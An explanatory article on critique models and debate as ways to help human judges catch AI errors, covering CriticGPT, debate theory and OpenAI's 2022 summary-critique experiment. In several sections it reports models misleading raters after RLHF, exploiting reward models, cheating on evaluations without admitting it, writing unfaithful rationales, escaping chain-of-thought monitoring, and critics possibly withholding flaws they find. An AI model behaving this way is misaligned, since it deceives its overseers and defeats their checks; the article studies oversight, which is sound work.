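# Critique models: using a second AI to find flaws in an answer and its rationale

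## Why a second model is asked to attack a rationale

A critique model, or critic, is an AI model that looks for faults in an AI model's answer. Most critics are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write their objections in ordinary prose. For example, a critic might write that a line of a program is unsafe or that a summary leaves out the main event. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the objection is right.

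Developers want critics because AI answers are becoming harder to check by reading them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and easier for the people rating its responses to miss. A model can also nearly always give reasons for its answer, and those reasons may read well even when the answer is wrong. A critic can attack the answer, the reasons or both.

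### A file-access function

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print a short example. A user wants a Python function that opens a file, given the file's path, and refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function first converts the path to an absolute one, which spells out the location from the top of the disk, and then makes a single test. Reduced to its working lines, it does this:

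```
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

Here, ChatGPT is the *answerer* and the function is its answer. The example has no *rationale*, meaning the answerer's reasons for its answer, but a good one is easy to invent. `abspath` removes every `..`, so a user cannot escape the folder by requesting `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, which becomes `/etc/passwd`. The next line rejects any path that does not begin with `/safedir`. Both statements are true, and a reviewer who tests the function will see it accept `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuse `/etc/passwd`.

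The function is still unsafe because `startswith()` compares characters without checking where a folder's name ends. A file in a neighbouring folder named `/safedir_old` passes the check because its path begins with the same eight characters. CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4, highlighted the `startswith()` line and warned that users could bypass it with similarly named folders or with symlinks. A symlink is an entry that redirects to another file, so a link inside `/safedir` can lead anywhere while its own path passes the check. CriticGPT recommended using a different Python function, `commonpath`, or a more robust method.

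That comment is a *critique*, a written claim that a particular part of an answer or rationale is wrong or missing, with the reason. It helps a judge because it is easy to check. The judge need not trust the critic or know much about file security, since making a folder called `/safedir_old` and asking for a file in it takes a minute. Checking also shows that CriticGPT was right about both flaws, but that the one remedy it named, `commonpath`, fixes only the first. `commonpath` compares whole folder names but does not follow symlinks, so the second flaw remains unless the programmer resolves the links beforehand.

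In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe the same arrangement as a series of tasks. The answerer takes a question Q and produces an answer A. The critic takes Q and A and produces a critique C. The judge takes all three and decides whether C is valid and helpful. One model can do more than one of these tasks, and when it criticises its own answer, this is called *self-critique*. A critique can also point out an omission. In one example, the answer places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

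### Why the rationale is weak evidence

Having the answerer explain itself is a poor substitute for a critic, because the model that made the mistake also writes the defence. A model that treats `startswith()` as a test of whether a file lies inside a folder will write the faulty line and defend it by claiming that the test keeps other files out. The code and rationale then agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement gives the judge no evidence that the code is correct.

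Asking a model outright whether anything is wrong does not help much either. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 runs each. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. When the testers asked about it, the models acknowledged the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

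Training can also teach a model to make convincing mistakes. Developers train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF directly optimises only the score. If hurried people approve confident and well-argued mistakes, the reward model will probably learn to score such mistakes highly, and the first model will learn to produce them.

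*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a case of a model exploiting its reward model. An agent learned to play an Atari game from a reward model that the researchers had stopped updating. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed.

It is less certain whether ordinary RLHF does something similar to rationales. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the model after RLHF defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll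 found major bugs in the code, which had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Optimising for human approval still creates an incentive to mislead people, which Chandna and colleagues do not question, but Wen and colleagues' 2024 figures are a poor guide to how strongly that incentive acts in a normal training run.

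The written reasons may also leave out what produced the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed, from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. A rationale that the model writes for a reader afterwards is further removed from how it reached the answer, so doubts about the chain of thought apply at least as strongly to the rationale.

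Coverage is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve with no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes. A model that can solve such hard problems without written working can still write a rationale, but nobody should treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

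This can all happen without any intent to hide. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI found the same drift in its own models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed it partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to use less computing power.

The evidence on faithfulness is more contested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. Where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up false justifications. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more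 than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates how often the written reasoning was unfaithful, though the objection does less to explain the made-up justifications.

RLHF may also affect a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the possibility that training a model's final outputs to look good also changes the reasoning written before them, because largely the same network produces both.

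A plausible rationale can mislead a machine judge too. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of actions in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It failed to flag 19% of them, and 51% when the records also included the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation for the model does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse, and in other experiments reading the chain of thought has helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. This one result suggests that giving a judge more of the answerer's own reasoning can make its judgments worse, which is a reason to have a second model argue against that reasoning, but it does not show that judges should ignore rationales.

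### Counting a critic's mistakes

Critics also make mistakes, which researchers measure with two standard metrics, recall and precision. Suppose a program contains 20 bugs, and a critic files 15 reports, of which 10 are right, each about a different bug. Its *recall* is the share of the bugs it reports, 10 out of 20, or 50%. Its *precision* is the share of its reports that are right, 10 out of 15, or about 67%. The other five reports are *false alarms*, which papers on critics often call hallucinated bugs or problems.

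Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the same critic reports everything that looks faintly suspicious, it might file 40 reports and be right in 16 of them. Recall rises to 80%, precision drops to 40%, and the judge now has to recognize 24 false alarms instead of five. OpenAI could adjust this balance by changing how aggressively its search procedure looked for problems. The best setting depends on the judge, because a false alarm wastes the time of a judge who tests every report but can lead one who takes reports on trust to reject a correct answer.

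Neither measure accounts for how serious a bug is. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other contains no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. The first has lower precision but is arguably more useful. They therefore had raters record both false claims and *nitpicks*, such as a complaint that a function's name is not very descriptive.

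Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of the bugs in an ordinary program. Experimenters often get round this by using *inserted errors*, flaws that they put into an answer on purpose. They can also use *natural errors*, which the answerer made unprompted, but a person has usually had to catch these before anyone can count them. McAleese and colleagues used both and found that neither is a fair sample. Their natural errors were typically easier to spot, since someone had already spotted them. The inserted errors were harder to spot and on average more severe, but they were not mistakes the model had made itself.

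### Origins in 2018

The idea of using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone comes from two 2018 proposals. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted that a person can demonstrate some tasks and can recognise when others are done well, such as a robot's backflip, without being able to perform them. For answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to detect, they imagined a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers. A supposed flaw may itself be mistaken, so they let the exchange continue as a debate between two agents in front of a human judge. For example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until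 it reaches a point that the judge can settle.

They expressed the gain in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how hard they are to solve or check. Write H(q, x) = 1 when the judge accepts answer x to question q. Training on the judge's approval alone looks for some x with H(q, x) = 1, and a persuasive wrong answer will do. Once an opponent can make a reply y, the condition becomes

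∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is an answer the judge still accepts whatever the opponent replies. The file-access function fails this condition, because a reply that names `/safedir_old` is enough to sink it. But the condition covers every possible reply, and a real critic writes only a few. It also protects nobody if the judge cannot recognise a good objection. Irving and colleagues rested the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regarded its truth in any particular setting as a matter for experiment.

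Later that year Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people first train an agent on a simpler job and then use it to help them evaluate the next agent on a harder one. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters, and a person would use their help to rate each novel. The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues conceded that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but they expected it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to write. The rationale for the `startswith()` check is an awkward case for that expectation, because each of its statements passes inspection yet the function is unsafe. Leike and colleagues also left open whether an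 assistant's mistakes would grow or fade as each agent helped to train the next.

Saunders and colleagues took up both proposals in 2022 and kept the assumption, reasoning that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Their version was much simpler than a debate. The critic wrote an objection, and a person decided without a reply from the answerer.

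## Three views of what a critic adds

Researchers give three reasons for expecting a written objection to help a judge. One is that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it, so a critic does the harder part for them. Another is that a critic helps only when it has something the judge lacks, such as a tool, a source or better judgement. The designers of debate emphasize rewards most, and expect a critic to be reliable when it wins by exposing the answerer's mistakes. The three reasons are compatible, but they predict different failures.

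### Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Jan Leike, who worked on both of OpenAI's papers about critics, makes this case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). If a language model writes an entire code base, a person would struggle to find every subtle bug in it. But if a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to look at that line and try the input.

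Leike uses this to sort the steps of recursive reward modelling into levels. People can judge level-one tasks, such as reporting a bug, without help, because they can confirm the bug themselves. To judge level-two tasks, which include writing the code base, they need help from an assistant trained on level one. Leike agreed with a questioner that level two alone would achieve a lot. He also conceded that the assistant might miss some bugs, and that at higher levels it becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant.

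Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can find mistakes in its own answers because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. One of their practice tasks shows why. The model receives a logical formula made of many clauses, such as "(not g) or f or a", and must set every letter to true or false so that each clause is true. Nine letters have 512 possible settings, and 100 letters have more than 10³⁰. In their example, the model set g to true and both f and a to false, and the critique names the clause above. A reader can see that all three parts of that clause are false without reading the rest of the formula or knowing how to solve it.

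Complexity theorists place this problem in a class called NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike notes that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and he argues that checking is easier than producing well beyond mathematics. For example, football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play as well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

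His most striking example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees deciding at random would also agree more than half the time. Committees can also agree because the same superficial qualities impress them both.

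Saunders and colleagues have a better argument, about knowledge that no judge has yet. If a common security hole exists that nobody has discovered, people who label programs as safe or unsafe will label the vulnerable ones safe, and a model that learns from those labels will repeat the mistake. A critic could still describe the hole, and a person who had never thought of it could follow the description and confirm it. If that works, critiques can extend human oversight beyond what any human already knows.

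The most important limit of the comparison with NP is that a critic's failure to find a flaw doesn't prove an answer sound. One good objection proves an answer wrong, but a sound answer must survive every possible objection, the ∀y in the debate proposal's formula. A patient reader can check every clause of the logical formula and be sure, but nobody can check every path that a user might type into a file-access function.

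When a critic finds no flaw in an answer, this is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is sound if the critic has high recall. Suppose that 30 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and that a critic catches half of these bugs and never raises a false alarm. It passes 85 programs, of which 15, or about 18%, are faulty. A critic that catches 90% of the bugs, also without false alarms, passes 73 programs, of which three, or about 4%, are faulty. Recall on natural errors is so hard to measure that a judge usually cannot tell whether a critic's recall is closer to 50% or 90%.

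The judge in the formula is also quick and never makes mistakes, unlike a person. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. Some objections only lead to harder questions. To check a plan for dealing with climate change, a person may have to judge claims about economics, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Other flaws are hard to describe. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but would find it hard to say why a particular photo does not show a dog. McAleese and colleagues raise a similar problem for code, where a bug may be spread over many lines with no single place to point to.

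Leike's essay lists its own exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two of his exceptions bear on critics. The first is work built to deceive. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would pass the code. The second is code too dangerous to run before review. Leike thinks that rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. The `/safedir_old` objection, by contrast, was easy to confirm because anyone can safely create a folder and try it.

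### A critique is worth what it adds to the judge

A more sceptical view starts from what the judge already has. Suppose the critic and judge share the same knowledge K and see the same question Q and answer A. If the critic writes its critique C from these alone, information theory gives

I(Z; C | Q, A, K) = 0,

where Z is whether the answer is correct. In words, a judge who had already drawn every conclusion from Q, A and K would learn nothing about Z by reading C. Real judges have limited time and miss things, so a critique can still help by directing them to the right line. But then the benefit comes from the judge looking at the line and seeing the problem. A judge who only notes that the critic disagrees has gained an opinion.

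A critic's opinion alone may not improve a judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge and critic each assess 70% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9%, and they disagree on the remaining 42%. Each is right in half of those disagreements, so accuracy stays at 70% whether the judge keeps its own assessment or adopts the critic's. If the judge can check the critic's reasons and settle every disagreement correctly, accuracy rises to 91%. If the judge and critic always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and accuracy stays at 70%.

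Research on self-correction is consistent with this view. McAleese and colleagues, citing *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023), say that models have improved their own answers more clearly when they received extra information at the correction stage than when they rechecked their answers without it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, define a condition that developers could test before relying on a critic, which they call a *usable advantage*. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also verify the critique rather than just summarise it. The condition held for three of the five pairs of models they tested, and a critic helped only in those three.

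Elasky and colleagues also tested an explanation suggested by Leike's argument, that critics help most when a model is much better at checking answers than at producing them. That gap did not predict where critics would help, but the gap between the critic and the judge did. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three pairs in which the critic helped were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the result. The judges were also language models, and the results might differ for a human judge, because people and models are good at different things.

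A critic can add something in several ways. It may be more able than the judge. It may have a tool, such as a computer on which it can create `/safedir_old` and run the function. It may have a source, such as the passport office's current processing times in the argument over Alaska and Bali. Or it may be no more accurate than the judge overall but make different mistakes, as in the arithmetic above.

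Earlier debate experiments may owe much of their success to the debaters' access to a source. In many of them, the judge answered questions about a story without reading it, while the debaters could quote from it. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage of debate over consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, shrinks when the judge can see the story too. The earlier experiments therefore show that a critic can help by finding decisive passages, but they provide less evidence about whether a critic can help with an answer the judge can already see in full.

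### The critic gains by exposing the answerer

Neither argument so far depends on how the critic is rewarded for objecting, but training shapes critics just as it shapes the models that write answers. A developer who trains a critic on human ratings rewards the objections that raters like, and raters can't penalize the critic for missing a flaw they missed too. In his later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is still optimistic, but he notes that some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on test cases or often lied. Training a critic could go wrong in similar ways.

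Irving and colleagues try to solve this by tying the critic's reward to the answerer's loss. In their debates, the judge picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. An agent that sees a flaw in its opponent's case and doesn't point it out therefore misses a chance to win. The agents may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

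Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two equally able honest agents would each win half the time. If one starts lying, the other can try to expose the lie, and the liar does worse than before as long as the judge sides with the exposure in more than half of the debates. The argument therefore depends heavily on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal also had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, which further penalizes lying.

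A debate about prime numbers shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond its ability. Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, but there are 78,498. Bob asks her to split the count into the numbers below 500,000 and the rest. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. She splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test one number. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

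If both sides play perfectly and the debate has enough rounds, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since no real model will play perfectly.

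Their proposal also changes what the judge can infer when no one points out a flaw. With a lone critic, that inference depends entirely on the critic's recall. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* explains that in the original proposal, the judge could take one debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game in which two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that it is green.

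They also ran a small experiment with software players and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. If the liar did not have to commit to one digit beforehand, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. Honesty had an advantage here, but the players could not lie about a pixel, while people arguing in prose have many more ways to mislead. The players also chose their moves by a search that could query the judge any number of times.

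The judge is another weak point in debate. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. If a judge already believes something false, the honest debater may be unable to change the judge's mind, and flattery would then win at equilibrium. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not using debate for those. A person who reads a single critique can be just as biased, although the critic in that case has not been trained to win.

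### A flaw that nobody can locate

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which of Alice's two figures is false, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 framework assumed an honest debater who could simulate an exponential number of steps. Real critics have limited computing power, and a dishonest answerer can exploit that.

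*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trick with another claim about primes. Alice says that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both know that she is wrong. Alice divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. If he challenges an interval at random, it probably contains no factor, and Alice divides it into ten more.

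Theorists call this an *obfuscated argument*. It also arose in debates between people that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran in 2020 on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a fatal error that their opponents could not locate. An honest opponent could say only that some step must be wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same of a sound long argument, so the judge can neither reject every argument that draws this complaint nor safely ignore the complaint.

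One solution, the 2023 scheme, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. An honest debater with modest computing power can then always win, even against an opponent with vastly more. For a large program, though, this means writing documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

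*Prover-estimator debate* tries to keep that efficiency without requiring the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. At each stage, Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error if she has named its direction correctly, and penalized if she has not. The rewards and penalties grow as the debate goes on, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

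Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor and neither player knows which. Bob says that each claim has a 90% chance of being true, but that they cannot all be true. Alice cannot do better. Whichever interval she picks is probably free of factors, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and after another round of the same method it is off by one, which leaves Alice with a tiny reward for hiding the flaw. In effect, the burden of proof has moved to Alice, because an error she cannot find herself no longer helps her.

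Bob can also cast small doubts on an honest argument, so the protocol protects honest provers only when their arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority would flip only if a quarter of the supportive studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to hold is far more fragile, with a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of misjudging each step can be enough to overturn the whole proof if the mistakes fall on different steps in different cases.

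For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), provided that she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. It also says that for any strategy Alice adopts, some estimator can hold her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. So across many questions, Alice does well only by being right. However, this guarantee requires a lot of computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover may earn as little as 1/256, so η must be smaller than that for Bob to tell honesty from dishonesty. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which contributes a factor of more than 65,000.

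The scheme also rejects correct answers that Alice can defend only with unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that, for code, Alice would supply enough tests that her case does not depend on any one of them. An error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

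*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way, which could make training unstable. The newer protocol makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does, on every individual question. To do this, it gives up an assumption of all the earlier theory, that a protocol can treat human judgement as a black box. These results are about ideal players, and it is not yet known whether trained models would play this way.

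### Where the views part

If confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, people with a critic should find more real errors than people without one, even when the critic is no more capable than the answerer. The comparison has to separate real errors from false alarms, because a judge who accepts every objection would also seem to find more. Those who stress added information would look at whether the judge tests an objection or takes it on trust, since only a judge who tests objections can do better than the critic.

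The views also differ about more capable models. Saunders and colleagues hope that an equally smart critic will be enough, which requires critics to get better at finding flaws as quickly as answerers get better at producing subtle ones. Irving and colleagues expect competition to make critics keep pace, since each agent trains against an improving opponent. But a reward for exposing errors cannot help a critic that does not notice them. If critic and answerer learned the same mistake from the same data, both could play honestly and neither would point it out to the judge.

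A critic might also detect a flaw and not report it. To people who rely on critics only to make checking easier, this looks like ordinary low recall, which a better critic should fix. On the incentive view, a better critic could make the problem worse if it is also better at working out that it gains nothing by reporting the flaw.

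## Do critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

OpenAI ran the first large test of this in 2022. Saunders and colleagues used *topic-based summarisation*, in which the answerer reads a text and summarises only the parts about one topic. The questions included what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990 and what an article says about forbidden things. OpenAI's contractors, called labellers in the paper, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. They avoided topics that could be answered with a keyword search, and usually included one that the text did not cover.

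### One model for five tasks

Saunders and colleagues trained a single language model to imitate the labellers at five tasks: writing a summary, judging whether a summary has a flaw, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the summary to address the critique.

In the video-game example, the narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and the passage ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", a character in Minecraft. The original summary left out this clue and mentioned only a medieval kingdom, while the rewritten one places the kingdom in Minecraft. A hurried reader could also miss the clue, but anyone who has seen the critique can find it in seconds.

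The labellers produced the training examples in rounds, first writing summaries, then criticising the model's summaries, and finally judging eight to 16 of the model's critiques for each summary. The model learned from those judgements to score a critique's helpfulness.

The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so the critic was no more capable than the answerer. It had no tools or sources that the labellers lacked, and they rated its critiques as substantially less helpful than critiques written by people. If its critiques still helped labellers find flaws, the likely reasons are that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, or that the critic and the labellers overlooked different flaws.

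### With and without eight critiques

For each question, the experimenters collected three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote an honest one and then a misleading one, with a flaw that was meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six other labellers, who had not seen the text, each received one of the three summaries, either with the critic's help or without it. Their job was to list as many flaws as they could, with no time limit, reading only as much of the text as they needed.

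People who had help saw up to eight critiques, ranked by helpfulness score. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
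| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers reported about 50% more flaws when they saw critiques, and they took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down. The critic also caught mistakes in summaries written by people. One honest summary of a story described a man looking for his coworker at "the court". The labeller without critiques gave it 7 out of 7, while the labeller with critiques adopted one pointing out that the two men work at a golf course.

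Most of the flaws that labellers reported with help came from the critic, and labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as the total number of flaws they found without help. Since the number of reported flaws rose by only half with help, labellers must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own. They may have skipped flaws that the critic had already named, or searched less hard once they had a list.

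In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a critique seems to have distracted a labeller from a larger flaw. The model had replied "No answer" to a question about forbidden things, although the article discusses several. The labeller without critiques called this a critical flaw and rated the reply 2 out of 7. The labeller with critiques adopted one about a single missing detail, a rabbi's ruling on a marriage, and rated the same reply 5 out of 7. This compares two different people on one question, so the difference could easily be chance.

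### Were the extra flaws real?

The 50% increase includes any weak objections that labellers accepted. Reports of omissions and of flaws that labellers graded as minor rose the most, while reports of inaccuracies and of major or critical flaws rose less.

A summary leaves out nearly everything in the text, so a critic can always name something missing. The labeller without help gave full marks to a summary about asynchronous programming, a way for a program to switch between several tasks. The labeller with help gave it 5 out of 7 and listed three omissions, including the fact that the scheduler is called an event loop. The summary did leave that out, but whether the omission is a flaw depends on how much detail the reader wants.

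Omissions are not always trivial. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records. When a summary was inaccurate, they complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented information. But the most worrying error was an invention, in a summary that described a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve as severe.

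Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to address the worry that labellers were accepting weak objections. The person who wrote each misleading summary also recorded its flaw and later checked whether other labellers had found it. In one case, the text said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and its own staff, but the misleading summary replaced the police with judges. The labeller who worked without critiques complained only that the summary left out some duties, while the labeller who was shown critiques adopted a critique of the false claim about judges.

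Labellers found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without, according to both the paper's results section and OpenAI's announcement of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). That is about two-thirds more often, though the paper's introduction says "50% more often", even in the latest version. The 45% and 27% figures each have a standard error of five percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 18 points is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

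The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other objections were valid. The share of valid objections hardly changed when labellers had a critic, which counts against the idea that they became careless. But they raised more objections in total, so the numbers of valid and invalid objections must both have risen, with invalid ones going from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

That check covered only summaries with a deliberate flaw. A good summary has no serious flaws, so if a critic always produces a list, a larger share of its criticisms would probably be false alarms. Some of the rise from 54% to 78% for the model's own summaries may therefore come from labellers who were persuaded to fault a good summary.

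The gain was also much less clear for flaws nobody had planted. The number of valid objections that the checkers counted as novel, presumably meaning ones that went beyond the planted flaw, rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that critiques help people find planted flaws, but weaker evidence about natural ones.

Labellers without help missed 73% of the planted flaws, which is also a little surprising because OpenAI acknowledged that the task is not hard and takes a person only about ten minutes. But the instructions told labellers to read no more than necessary, and a critic that has processed the whole text can save them from reading it. Nobody compared the critic's help with paying labellers to read everything, or with giving them a second labeller's notes. The critic had learned from the same pool of labellers,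 so to some extent it was passing on the kind of objections their colleagues would have made. Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written.

### From finding flaws to choosing the better summary

Developers who use human feedback often need people to say which of two answers is better, and a longer list of flaws does not guarantee a better choice. Saunders and colleagues originally wanted to test whether critiques improve such choices. They treated the combined view of five unassisted labellers as the correct answer and measured whether critiques brought a single labeller closer to it.

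Critiques written by people improved labellers' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The model's critiques made labellers faster, but improved accuracy only slightly, and that improvement was not statistically significant. The experimenters gave up on this design because it needed far more labelling to show an effect. Since human critiques did help, the format seems sound, and the 2022 model's critiques were probably not good enough.

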